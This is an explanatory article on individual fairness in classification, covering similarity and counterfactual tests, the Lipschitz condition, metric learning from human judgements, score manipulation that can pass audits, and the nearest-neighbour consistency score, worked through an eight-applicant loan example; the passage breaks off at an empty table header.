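# Individual fairness in classification: similarity, consistency and counterfactual tests, and why they are hard to estimate

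## What it means to test a classifier's treatment of one person

Individual fairness is a family of standards for how automated decisions treat a particular person. The better-known group standards concern averages over groups, such as men and women or racial groups. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use statistical models to help them make decisions about people, and someone denied a loan may want to know more than how the model performs on average. Computer scientists have developed tests of individual treatment that an analyst can run on a table of data. Most of these tests measure whether the model treats similar people alike, or whether it would have treated the same person the same way if their race, sex or other protected characteristic had been different.

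### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a function that takes what an organisation knows about a person and guesses something the organisation does not know, such as whether the person will repay a loan. Many classifiers compute a score, which is a single number, and compare it with a threshold. The textbook chapter *Classification* illustrates this with the body mass index, a score equal to weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A clinic turns that score into a classifier if it flags everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. A lender does much the same with a credit score. The prediction Ŷ equals 1 if r(x) ≥ t and 0 otherwise, where x stands for the person's features, r for the score and t for the threshold. Y stands for the true outcome, which the lender learns only later, if at all.

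A tester must first specify whether "treatment" means the model's score or its decision, because the two can lead to different verdicts on the same model. Suppose the threshold for a loan is 50, and two applicants score 49 and 51. The model has scored them almost identically, but only one gets a loan.

The data for such a test are usually tabular, with one row for each person and one column for each recorded characteristic. The classifier's only information about a person is their row, so any classifier that doesn't use randomness makes the same prediction for two people with identical rows, even if they differ in ways the table doesn't record.

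### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic on which decisions should not unfairly depend. Which characteristics qualify is a legal and moral question, not a statistical one, and the list changes over time. In US lending, the list comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Congress included sex and marital status in 1974, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights.

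Deleting the protected column before building a model may not remove the information it held, because other columns may carry the same information. Researchers call this precaution fairness through unawareness. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* describes the folk theory behind it, that a model which never sees race cannot discriminate on race. A feature that carries information about the protected column is called a proxy. A common example, used in *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), is the zip code (the US postcode), which can correlate strongly with ethnicity.

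Many weak proxies can together reveal a protected attribute. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. A visit alone is a poor predictor of someone's sex, but a browsing history contains many such clues, which together allow quite accurate guesses. If an engineer deletes the protected column, a model that used it will tend to reconstruct the same information from the remaining columns and compute essentially the same function as before. This is less of a risk in small tables with carefully chosen columns, though even a single column can be a strong enough proxy.

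"Proxy" has a narrower meaning in current US credit rules than in statistics. For decades those rules referred to an "effects test", under which a lender might be held liable for a neutral policy that fell more heavily on a protected group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules, removed the test in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The new commentary covers a neutral criterion only if it works as a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people by protected characteristic. The change has an effective date of 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two organisations challenged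 it in court that October. An analyst can detect a statistical proxy from a table of data, but the table doesn't record intention, so a fairness test and a legal finding may well disagree.

### Eight applicants and two rules

To illustrate the tests, suppose eight people apply for a loan. The lender records each person's group, A = 1 or A = 0, and income in thousands. It is considering two ways of deciding whom to approve.

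The income rule approves anyone with an income of at least 50. The skill rule first subtracts 10 from the income of everyone in group 1, but not group 0, then approves anyone whose result is at least 45.

| Applicant | Group (A) | Income | Income rule | Income after the skill rule's adjustment | Skill rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62 | approve | 52 | approve |
| 2 | 1 | 56 | approve | 46 | approve |
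| 3 | 1 | 52 | approve | 42 | refuse |
| 4 | 1 | 44 | refuse | 34 | refuse |
| 5 | 0 | 53 | approve | 53 | approve |
| 6 | 0 | 47 | refuse | 47 | approve |
| 7 | 0 | 43 | refuse | 43 | refuse |
| 8 | 0 | 36 | refuse | 36 | refuse |

The skill rule gets its name from the assumption that members of group 1 earn 10 thousand more than equally skilled members of group 0, for reasons unrelated to skill. If that is true, subtracting 10 thousand from group 1's incomes puts everyone on one scale, and the adjusted income measures a skill that the lender never observed. The eight rows do not establish this assumption. Average income is 53.5 thousand in group 1 and 44.75 thousand in group 0, but that gap of 8.75 thousand could have many causes.

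The income rule and the skill rule each approve four people, and their decisions differ for only two applicants. Applicant 3 gets the loan only under the income rule, and applicant 6 only under the skill rule. But the income rule approves 3/4 of group 1 and 1/4 of group 0, while the skill rule approves 2/4 of each.

The income rule doesn't use A, so it passes the unawareness check. It still approves one group at three times the rate of the other, because income is a proxy for A in this table. Guessing "group 1" for incomes of 50 or more and "group 0" for the rest would be right for six of the eight applicants. The skill rule reaches equal approval rates by using A directly. If A stood for race or sex, a US lender could not adopt this rule as a credit scoring system, because the CFPB commentary allows age but no other protected characteristic as a variable in such a system. An auditor can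 still ask which rule is fairer to applicant 6.

The example is also simple because it has only one protected attribute, with two possible values. Real people have several protected attributes, many of which have more than two values. Bian and You (2025) write in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* that most published fairness measures make the same simplification, and they consider this a serious shortcoming.

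### What group criteria leave out

The best-known group criterion, demographic parity, requires the rate of favourable predictions, here the approval rate, to be equal across groups, or P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). The skill rule satisfies it, but the income rule does not. A second criterion, equalized odds, requires equal approval rates across groups among the people who would repay, and also among those who would not. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objecting that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor when the groups repay at different rates. The loan table has no column for repayment, so it cannot be used to check equalized odds.

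Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this sort "oblivious". To check one, an analyst needs only the joint distribution of the prediction, the protected attribute and, for some criteria, the true outcome. If each has two possible values, the distribution consists of eight proportions, which the analyst can estimate closely from a decent sample. The analyst does not need the other features or access to the model's workings, which companies often keep private. This large practical advantage helps explain why group criteria dominate in applied work.

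A criterion that ignores applicants' features cannot assess how one person is treated, because it cannot detect when a lender refuses a strong application and accepts a weak one. Suppose a lender approves applicants 1, 2, 7 and 8. The approval rate is 2/4 in each group, the same as under the skill rule, so demographic parity holds. Yet the lender rejects applicant 5, who has an income of 53, and approves applicant 8, who has an income of 36, although both belong to group 0.

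A selection process can choose from two groups at equal rates and still treat particular people unfairly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a firm that deliberately picks unqualified members of a group to build a record against that group. It also mentions employers who are audited on how many minority candidates they interview but take less care to interview the best ones. Ignorance can have a similar effect. In another of the paper's examples, the most talented students in one community go into engineering, and the most talented in another go into finance. A recruiter who knows only the second community looks for finance students in both, takes equal shares from each, and misses the most talented students in the first.

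### Two questions about one person

The similarity question is whether a classifier treats similar people alike. Its modern form comes from Dwork and colleagues, who start from the principle that two people who are similar with respect to a particular task should be treated similarly. They make this precise with a similarity metric, a function that measures how different two people are for the purpose of that one decision. Their formal requirement, the Lipschitz condition, is that two people's predictions differ by no more than the distance between the people.

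The other question, the counterfactual question, is whether this person would have received the same treatment with a different protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gave it its standard form: a decision is fair to an individual if it is the same in the actual world and in a counterfactual world in which that individual belonged to a different demographic group. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* introduces this as a special case of the similarity question, in which the similar person is the individual's own counterfactual self. In practice, though, testing one is very different from testing the other.

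The table already has the data needed for the similarity question. Applicants 3 and 5 have incomes of 52 and 53, and both have decisions under each rule. The tester must still judge whether a person from group 1 with an income of 52 and a person from group 0 with an income of 53 are similar for the purpose of lending, which the data can't settle. One analyst may say that they plainly are, since borrowers repay loans out of income, whichever group they belong to. Another may hold that the same income reflects more skill in a group that the labour market underpays.

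The counterfactual question has the opposite difficulty. The comparison is clearly with the same person in the other group, but only one of the two rows exists. The lender recorded A = 0 and an income of 47 for applicant 6. The other row would have A = 1 and whatever income this person would have had after going through school, job interviews and promotions as a member of group 1. That income was never observed. A larger sample does not help, because each new applicant also has only one value of A and one income, and none of them supplies the missing row for applicant 6.

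One substitute is to find a real person in group 1 who resembles applicant 6 on paper. But that person has different talents and luck, and Kusner and colleagues stress that comparing different individuals with the same recorded features is substantially different from asking about the same individual. The other substitute, called an attribute flip, is to change the 0 in applicant 6's row to a 1, leave the income at 47 and run the classifier again. This is easy to do and helps show whether the classifier uses A directly, but it assumes that applicant 6 would also have earned 47 in group 1. If group membership affects pay, the flipped row does not describe applicant 6 as they would have been in group 1.

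The literature uses the word "counterfactual" for two different tests. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) defines a person's counterfactual counterpart as identical in every non-sensitive characteristic, so it is the same row of data with only the sensitive attribute A changed. In Kusner and colleagues' definition, the features that depend on A change with it, while the person's unobserved background factors stay the same. Computing this counterpart requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature arises. Two auditors may therefore both report that a lender passed a "counterfactual" test after running different tests.

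Answering the two individual questions requires a defensible metric for one and an unobservable row of data for the other, neither of which group criteria need. Benítez-Peña and colleagues attribute the rarity of individual fairness in deployed systems mainly to the difficulty of specifying a metric. Whether individual and group standards conflict is a separate dispute.

### The order of the work

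The complaint often determines which test to use. An applicant who says "Someone just like me got the loan" is asking whether the classifier treats similar people similarly, which is a similarity test. "I would have got the loan if I were a man" requires a counterfactual test, because no amount of evidence about similar people directly shows whether the decision would have been different for her.

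Next the tester defines the comparison. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, observe that individual fairness can be put into practice only once someone has specified a meaningful comparison structure. For the similarity question, the tester chooses a distance measure and a set of people to apply it to. For the counterfactual question, the tester specifies which columns would have changed along with A, and by how much.

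The computation should come third because, even with eight applicants, a tester who can choose the comparison after seeing the decisions has a fair chance of finding one that makes the lender look good or bad.

Finally, the tester has to state their assumptions. Zhao and Ng propose a method that compares each person's prediction with a weighted average over that person's neighbours. Under this method, a change in the reference population can alter a person's fairness score even when their own prediction stays the same. A tester who reports a result about applicant 6 therefore has to list the people they compared the applicant with and give the distance they used to select them. For a counterfactual result about what applicant 6 would have earned in group 1, the tester also has to give the size of the pay gap they used and their grounds for believing it applies to this applicant.

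## Deciding who counts as similar, and testing the similarity condition

Written as a formula, the Lipschitz condition of Dwork and colleagues is that, for every pair of people x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d is the similarity metric, and D measures how differently the classifier M treats the two people.

M is a randomised classifier, which gives each person a probability for each outcome and then draws the outcome using those probabilities. An ordinary yes-or-no rule is the special case where every probability is 0 or 1. The simplest choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all outcomes. With only two outcomes, it equals the gap between two people's chances of approval. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) uses this simplification.

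### The condition on the loan table

Suppose everyone agrees that only income matters for the loan, and the tester sets the distance between two applicants to their income gap, in thousands, divided by 40. Applicants 3 and 6 have incomes of 52 thousand and 47 thousand, so they are 5/40 = 0.125 apart. The income rule approves applicant 3 with probability 1 and applicant 6 with probability 0, a difference of 1, which is eight times the 0.125 that the condition allows.

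A lottery can satisfy the condition. If the lender approves each applicant with probability (income − 30)/40, applicant 3 has a 0.55 chance of approval and applicant 6 has a 0.425 chance. The difference is 0.125, which equals the distance between the two applicants. The difference in chances equals the distance for every other pair too, because both are the income gap divided by 40.

No yes-or-no rule can satisfy the condition here unless it gives everyone the same answer. The largest distance in the table, between applicants 1 and 8, is 0.65, while an approval and a refusal are always 1 apart. So the skill rule fails too. More generally, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) show in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that if people's features fill a connected region, such as a cube, only constant yes-or-no rules satisfy the condition, because any cut-off has almost identical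 people on either side of it.

A tester can avoid this by testing the score instead of the decision, but passing that test is weak evidence about the decisions. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, notes that applying a threshold to a score that satisfies the condition can produce a rule that violates it. For example, if the lender replaces the lottery with a rule that approves everyone whose probability is at least 0.5, the result is exactly the income rule.

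Actually running the lottery has a different drawback. With independent draws, there is a 19% chance that the lender refuses applicant 3 and approves applicant 6, who earns less. Applicant 3 may not find that fair.

The verdict also depends on the divisor, 40. If the tester divides by 5 instead, the distance between applicants 3 and 6 is 1, and no refused applicant is closer to an approved one, so the income rule passes. Dwork and colleagues warn that total variation distance works only with a metric scaled so that similar people are close to 0 apart and very dissimilar people are close to 1 apart.

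They offer an alternative for D, the largest log ratio between the two people's probabilities of any outcome. With this measure, a distance d well above 1 still imposes a constraint, but a weak one. The measure is also stricter. For applicants 3 and 6, the lottery gives D = ln(0.55/0.425), or about 0.26, so the lottery fails the similarity condition if d stays the same.

### Finding the best rule that satisfies the condition

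Many classifiers satisfy the condition for a given metric. Dwork and colleagues let the organisation choose among them with a loss function, which measures how bad each outcome is for each person. The organisation then minimises expected loss subject to the Lipschitz condition. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

For the loan table, the unknowns are eight approval probabilities between 0 and 1. Each of the 28 pairs of applicants adds two inequalities, p_x − p_y ≤ d(x, y) and p_y − p_x ≤ d(x, y). Suppose the lender wants to follow the income rule and counts a loss of 1 for each decision that departs from it. The smallest expected loss is 2.675, which the lottery achieves. The incomes of the applicants the rule approves add up to 53 thousand more than those of the applicants it refuses, so under the similarity condition their approval probabilities can add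 up to at most 53/40 = 1.325 more. Under the income rule itself this difference is 4, and the smallest expected loss is the gap between the two, 4 − 1.325 = 2.675. Refusing everyone or approving everyone would give a loss of 4.

The program grows quickly, since 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs. It also covers only the people on the list, so the lender must find a way to extend the solution to new applicants. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, show that the exact condition does not generalise from a training set to the population, but a weaker version does. The weaker version requires only that a random pair of people satisfy the condition with high probability.

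### Setting the metric in public

Dwork and colleagues expect the metric to come from outside the organisation, perhaps from a regulator or a civil rights group, and to stay public and open to revision. They point out that lenders already use metrics of a sort, such as credit scores. They also allow for adjusted metrics, and compare these to how some college admissions offices add points to disadvantaged students' test scores.

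An adjustment can reverse which of two rules has the larger worst violation. The table below shows each loan rule's worst violation, as a multiple of what the condition allows, using first the plain income gap and then the income gap after the skill rule's adjustment.

| Metric | Income rule | Skill rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income gap ÷ 40 | 8 times (applicants 3 and 6) | 40 times (applicants 3 and 5) |
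| Adjusted income gap ÷ 40 | 40 times (applicants 3 and 7, and 2 and 6) | 13 times (applicants 2 and 7) |

A regulator choosing between these metrics would have to decide whether group 1's extra 10 thousand should count, which is already a question about fairness. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) raises the general objection that defining an agreed metric would seem to require solving a non-trivial fairness problem first. Existing scores don't remove the difficulty, because a credit score may itself encode historical discrimination, as Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) observe in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, knew of no widely accepted metric for most tasks.

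### Asking people to judge similarity

Someone who can't write down a metric may still be able to say which of two applicants a third one resembles more. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, builds a metric from the answers of a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the task well. The arbiter answers comparative questions, such as whether applicant 6 is closer to applicant 3 or to applicant 8, and numerical ones, such as how far apart applicants 3 and 6 are. Ilvento assumes that consistent numbers are much harder to give, so her procedure asks for few of them:

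1. Choose one person as a representative, say applicant 6.
2. Use comparative questions to sort everyone else by distance from applicant 6.
3. Ask for the numerical distance to the first and last people in the sorted list. If these differ by more than a tolerance α, split the list in half and repeat for each half. Otherwise, give everyone in that stretch the same distance.
4. Estimate the distance between any two people as the difference between their distances from applicant 6.

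For N people, this takes on the order of N log N comparative questions, while the number of numerical questions grows only with the larger of 1/α and log N. With 1,000 people and a tolerance of α = 0.05, that is about 10,000 easy comparative questions and a few dozen hard numerical ones.

The estimates never exceed the true distances by more than α. Ilvento accepts underestimates because a classifier that satisfies the condition with distances that are too small also satisfies it with the true ones. But underestimates can make the condition needlessly strict. Suppose the arbiter has the plain income metric in mind. Applicant 3 is 0.125 above applicant 6, and applicant 7 is 0.1 below. The procedure subtracts one distance from the other and puts applicants 3 and 7 only 0.025 apart, when their true distance is 0.225. The lender would have to treat applicants with incomes of 52 and 43 almost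 identically.

Ilvento's remedy is to use several representatives and keep the largest estimate for each pair. In this table, adding applicant 8, who has the lowest income, as a representative recovers every distance. In general, the estimate for a pair is too low by at most 2γ if either person is within γ of a representative.

The basic method needs an arbiter who never changes their mind or contradicts themselves, and multiple arbiters must all agree. Ilvento also gives a version that tolerates limited error and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to judge. Applying the metric to new people also requires assuming that a learning algorithm can predict whether someone is within a given distance of a representative.

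In *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026) drop the numerical questions and allow for mistakes by the judges. They assume that judges usually answer correctly when one distance is much larger than the other, and almost at random when the two are nearly equal. They also assume a Mahalanobis distance, which weights columns and combinations of columns, and fit the weights that make the judges' answers most likely. The method closely recovered the true metric on synthetic data and on real tables, including one of credit card defaults.

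However, the judges in these experiments were simulated. Olson and colleagues generated a random metric for each dataset, then drew answers from the same error model that the method assumes. The synthetic runs had 120 people and used about half of all possible triplets, or some 840,000 answers, which is more than any panel of loan officers would give. The experiments therefore show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but not how well it would work with a realistic number of human answers.

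*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019), which concerns a tool for predicting reoffending, uses people's absolute ratings to learn a fairness metric. It uses ratings because, although comparisons may be easier to make, organisations may already have records of past ratings.

### Learning which differences to ignore

An analyst can also start from differences that should not count. Mukherjee and colleagues' method, FACE, needs groups of people whom someone has judged comparable, meaning that they differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. It finds the directions in which people within these groups vary most, treats that variation as an effect of the protected attribute, and removes those directions from the distance.

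The loan table has two columns, A and income. Suppose the analyst treats a member of group 1 and a member of group 0 as comparable if their incomes are equal. Comparable people then differ only in A, so FACE removes A and leaves a metric based on income. Suppose instead that the analyst pairs each member of group 0 with a member of group 1 who earns 10 thousand more. Comparable people then differ by 1 in A and 10 in income, so FACE removes that combined direction and leaves a metric based on income minus 10 × A, the adjusted income that the skill rule uses. The algebra is the same in both cases, so the metric depends on which pairs the analyst chooses.

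FACE goes wrong if people in a "comparable" group also differ in ways that matter. Mukherjee and colleagues bound the error by the sum of two terms. The first comes from limited data and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparable pairs. The second is 1/(r − 1), where r is the ratio of the weakest protected variation to the strongest other variation within the pairs, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. This term is 0.25 if r is 5, and 1 if r is 2, which is the largest error possible.

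Their other method, EXPLORE, takes pairs that people have labelled comparable or not comparable and fits a metric under which the probability of the label "comparable" is 1 at distance zero and falls as distance grows. EXPLORE handles noisy labels better than FACE but makes less use of large comparable groups. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE where people can supply clean groups, such as sets of first names that a text classifier should treat alike, and EXPLORE where there is less agreement. Lending is probably a case with less agreement, since the loan example centres on a dispute about which pairs are comparable. Models trained with the learned metrics were fairer on three tasks prone to gender or racial bias.

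### Working from a small sample of distances

Kim and colleagues avoid learning the metric. They assume a panel of experts can give rough distances for a small random sample of pairs. No such sample can guarantee the Lipschitz condition for every pair, so they replace it with a condition on averages. The analyst lists many sets of pairs, called comparisons, and within each set the average difference in treatment must not exceed the average distance plus a small allowance τ.

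The number of distances needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the analyst can use a very large collection of comparisons. It also grows with 1/τ² and with 1/γ, where γ is the share of all pairs that the smallest comparison contains, so including very small comparisons requires many more distances. The same algorithm can adjust an existing model's predictions without its original training data.

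A lender in the loan table can pass a test based on averages while treating two similar applicants very differently. Suppose everyone has a 0.5 chance of approval except applicant 5, who has none, and the only comparison is across all 16 pairs with one person from each group. The lender passes because the average difference in treatment, 0.125, is smaller than the average distance, 0.26. Yet applicant 5 has an income of 53, while applicant 3, with an income of 52, has a 0.5 chance. The lender fails a narrower comparison, limited to pairs from different groups in which both people earn more than 50, because the average difference is 0.5 and the average distance is 0.11.

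Kim and colleagues prove that narrow comparisons restore some protection for individuals. If the average distance within a comparison is at most ε, then at least a fraction 1 − p of its pairs exceed the original condition's limit by no more than (ε + τ)/p, if at all. With ε = 0.02, τ = 0.03 and p = 0.25, at least three quarters of the pairs exceed the limit by no more than 0.2. An applicant can't tell from this result whether a pair that includes them is among those.

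### Checking a fitted model

After choosing a metric, an auditor can check every pair in a small table. The income rule and the skill rule each give opposite decisions to the two members of 16 of the 28 pairs, and under the plain income metric all 16 violate the condition. The share of violating pairs is therefore 57% for both rules, but the worst violation is 8 times the permitted difference for the income rule and 40 times for the skill rule. An auditor should report both the share of violating pairs and the size of the worst violation.

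Auditors need to sample pairs of people from large tables. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) measures individual unfairness as the probability that two randomly chosen people violate the condition. If an auditor draws 1,000 independent pairs and finds no violations, the 95% upper limit on that probability is about 0.3%. In a table of 100,000 people, up to about 15 million pairs could still violate the condition. Also, when a table has many columns, most random pairs are far apart, and the condition is easy to satisfy for distant pairs. The auditor can sample close pairs more heavily, an idea related to the nearest-neighbour score, but must report doing so because the result no longer describes random pairs.

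Another approach is to search for the worst pair of real applicants, the one with the largest ratio of treatment gap to distance. Olson and colleagues caution that this maximum can vary a lot between experiments because it depends on a single pair. The auditor can also search among hypothetical people, starting from a real applicant and looking for feature changes that the metric counts as small but that most change the model's output. This can reveal problems that no pair in the table shows, but it can also produce people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

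Olson and colleagues summarize such searches with a statistic that Maity, Xue and colleagues proposed in *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021). For each person, the auditor searches for a nearby point where the model's error is much larger, then divides the error there by the error at the person's actual features. The statistic is the average of these ratios, and a value well above 1 is evidence of unfairness.

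Because the summary is an average, an auditor can put a confidence interval around it. Suppose a search on 400 randomly sampled borrowers gives an average ratio of 1.30 with a standard deviation of 0.80. The standard error is 0.80/√400 = 0.04, and the 95% interval runs from 1.22 to 1.38. The interval is clear evidence that the average ratio exceeds 1, but not that it exceeds a tolerance of 1.25.

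The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for a wrong metric or for a search that misses the worst points and so makes the model look fairer than it is. Five of the ten ratios in Olson and colleagues' main results are slightly below 1, which could not happen if the search always found a point with a larger error. The measure also requires true outcomes, so nobody can compute it for the loan table, which has no repayment column. When the model's error for someone is close to zero, a trivial change can produce a very large ratio.

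### Treating everyone equally badly

Even a perfect test of the condition would miss some unfairness. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. It meets the condition because it treats everyone the same, but capable applicants could rightly complain. In another of his examples, the makers of a system that scores people's risk of reoffending raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. The differences between scores stay the same, so the condition still holds.

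Dwork and colleagues had already noted that constant classifiers satisfy the condition, and they use the loss function to select a useful one. With the loss used above, the lender would prefer the lottery to refusing everyone. But a lender that feared defaults enough would choose a loss function that makes refusing everyone the best option. Räz replies that universal rejection is expensive for the organisation and need not be discrimination, since it does not single out a group.

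Fleisher rejects the reply that his examples involve some wrong other than unfairness, partly because an applicant who was turned down and called the treatment unfair would seem to be right. He concludes that similar treatment is at best a necessary condition for fairness, and that the test is one tool among several. An auditor should therefore report approval rates and error rates alongside the similarity result.

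His worry about human arbiters matters more for anyone building a metric. Averaging over many judges reduces random error but preserves any bias they share, which then becomes part of the metric. If most loan officers unconsciously see applicants from one group as less like "good borrowers", a metric learned from their answers would place those applicants further from everyone else, and the condition would permit larger differences in treatment. Fleisher suggests combining learned metrics with group criteria, which can detect biases that appear only in aggregate. If the metric is published, outsiders can also check how far apart it places two people who differ only in group.

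Fleisher also argues that the metric always depends on earlier moral judgements. He compares a university whose model favours white applicants because racism makes them more likely to succeed there with one whose model gives Black applicants extra points to offset disadvantage. Each model can satisfy the condition under a metric that takes race into account, so the condition doesn't distinguish between them. This is a strong objection to using individual fairness as a definition of fairness. The objection is weaker when individual fairness is used as an audit, because the metric then records a judgement someone has already made and the test checks whether the model follows it.

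### Scores that pass and still disadvantage a group

Fleisher's examples harm everyone alike. Räz proves that an organisation can also lower one group's average score more than another's while still satisfying the condition. It can do this by applying a function that never moves two scores further apart, so if the original scores satisfied the condition, the new ones must too.

One such function maps all scores in an interval to a single value and lowers the scores above the interval to close the gap. Another, which Räz calls folding, reverses the order of scores within an interval. The table shows both applied to the lottery's probabilities. The first function changes every probability between 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.6, and the second reverses the order of those between 0.425 and 0.55.

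| Applicant | Group (A) | Income | Lottery | After squeezing | After folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 56 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1 | 52 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 1 | 44 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0 | 53 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.325 |
| 6 | 0 | 47 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 7 | 0 | 43 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 8 | 0 | 36 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

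Squeezing lowers group 1's average from 0.59 to 0.53 and leaves group 0's average unchanged. Folding lowers group 1's average by about 0.19 and group 0's by about 0.06. It also ranks applicant 3, with an income of 52, below applicant 7, with an income of 43, even though every pair still satisfies the condition.

In an earlier version of the paper, Räz (2022) proves this for folding case by case. Two scores on the same side of each fold stay as far apart as before. If one is ε above a fold and the other δ below it, they start ε + δ apart and end up |ε − δ| apart, which is never more. Similarly, folding a strip of paper can't move two points on it further apart.

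The manipulation has limits. Räz's result for squeezing assumes that the targeted group has more people in the interval and that both groups have equal shares above it. A function that never widens gaps must lower a higher score by at least as much as a lower one, so if one group is ahead throughout, as group 1 is here, this method cannot increase its lead in average score. The risk is greater for groups with equal averages but different spreads. If one group scores 0.5 and 0.5 and another scores 0.3 and 0.7, capping scores at 0.5 lowers only the second group's average.

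An auditor who has the earlier scores can detect folding by checking whether the ranking has changed. Squeezing creates ties but never reverses a ranking. Räz points out that it can happen innocently, when an organisation normalises scores or sorts people into risk bins. Comparing group averages before and after would catch both changes in the table.

Choosing the metric is an easier way to cheat. Räz shows that if a metric puts any two people with different data at distance 1, and no two people have the same data, every classifier passes. All eight loan applicants have different incomes, so under such a metric any rule the lender chose would pass. This is another reason for someone other than the lender to set the metric.

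### Showing who was wronged

Applicants need evidence to challenge a decision. Ben-David and colleagues argue that individual fairness differs from group fairness because a violation of an individual standard should always have finite evidence, a small set of people and decisions that proves the violation whatever happens to everyone else. For the Lipschitz condition, two people are enough. Given the income metric, the rows and decisions of applicants 3 and 6 prove that the income rule violates the condition. Violations of demographic parity have no such evidence, because further applicants can change whether the approval rates are equal. The skill rule approves 2/4 of each group, but one more applicant would make the rates unequal, and another could make them equal again.

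They also argue that a violation should have a direction. The Lipschitz condition is symmetric, so it shows that the lender treated applicants 3 and 6 too differently, but not which of them the lender wronged. Someone bringing a legal complaint has to show that they were harmed. Ranking approval above refusal makes it clear that applicant 6 did worse.

Meritocratic fairness, another individual standard, forbids preferring a less qualified person to a more qualified one. It allows cut-offs, which the Lipschitz condition does not. If income measures qualification, the income rule meets this standard, while the skill rule is unfair to applicant 3 because it refuses them and approves applicant 6, who earns less. If adjusted income measures qualification, the skill rule meets the standard, and the income rule is unfair to applicants 6 and 7 because it approves applicant 3 ahead of them. The tester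 still has to decide what counts as qualification, but ranking applicants requires less than setting a numerical distance for every pair. If some pairs can be left unranked, a ranking may also suit cases where, as Fleisher argues, the relevant values can't all go on one scale.

The direction of change also matters when an organisation repairs a violation. Ben-David and colleagues describe a group of similar people of whom a classifier approves one and refuses the rest. A count of mistreated people includes everyone who was refused, but the minimum number of decisions that must change is one, because the organisation can satisfy the condition by refusing the person it approved, which makes that person worse off and helps nobody.

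## Computing the consistency score from nearest neighbours

To compute the consistency score, the analyst takes each person, finds the k people with the most similar rows, averages their predictions, and measures the gap between that average and the person's own prediction. The score is one minus the average gap, so a score of 1 means that everyone's prediction equals their neighbours' average. The metric only has to rank people by closeness, which is less than the Lipschitz condition requires. Dividing income gaps by 5 instead of 40 changed whether the income rule satisfied the Lipschitz condition, but it doesn't change the consistency score, because everyone keeps the same neighbours.

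Zemel, Wu and colleagues introduced the score in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013) to evaluate a method that replaces each person's row with a description designed to hide their group and keep everything else. They tested the method on 1,000 German bank customers, 45,222 US census records and 147,473 patients. It had a higher consistency score than the alternatives they tried on all three datasets. They suggest this is probably because its training rewards preserving information about people's features.

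### The formula and a misprint

Many analysts compute the score with AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit. The current documentation of AIF360 gives the formula as

1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |,

where n is the number of people, ŷᵢ is person i's prediction, and the inner sum runs over that person's k nearest neighbours. The default is k = 5.

The original paper by Zemel and colleagues has a different formula, which adds up the neighbours' predictions without dividing by k and divides the whole sum by nk instead of n. The documentation for AIF360 version 0.3.0 repeats this misprint, and AIF360 had corrected it by version 0.4.0. Suppose k = 2 and the lender approves an applicant and both neighbours. The gap between the applicant's prediction and the neighbours' average should be 0, but the misprinted formula compares the applicant's 1 with the neighbours' sum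 of 2, which gives a gap of 1. On the loan table, with neighbours chosen by income, the misprinted formula would give the income rule a score of 0.75 instead of 1.00.

In the source of AIF360's dataset metrics, the function's description gives the misprinted, undivided formula, but the code a few lines below takes the mean. Zemel and colleagues' paper does not make clear which version they computed, but they read values close to one as a sign that a model treats similar inputs similarly. That reading only makes sense for the mean, because with k = 5 the undivided formula gives 0.2 to a model that approves everyone and 1 to a model that refuses everyone.

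### Two distances and opposite rankings

The table below shows each applicant's two nearest neighbours, measured first by income and then by the skill rule's adjusted income, and the resulting gap under each rule.

| Applicant | Nearest two by income | Gap, income rule | Gap, skill rule | Nearest two by adjusted income | Gap, income rule | Gap, skill rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
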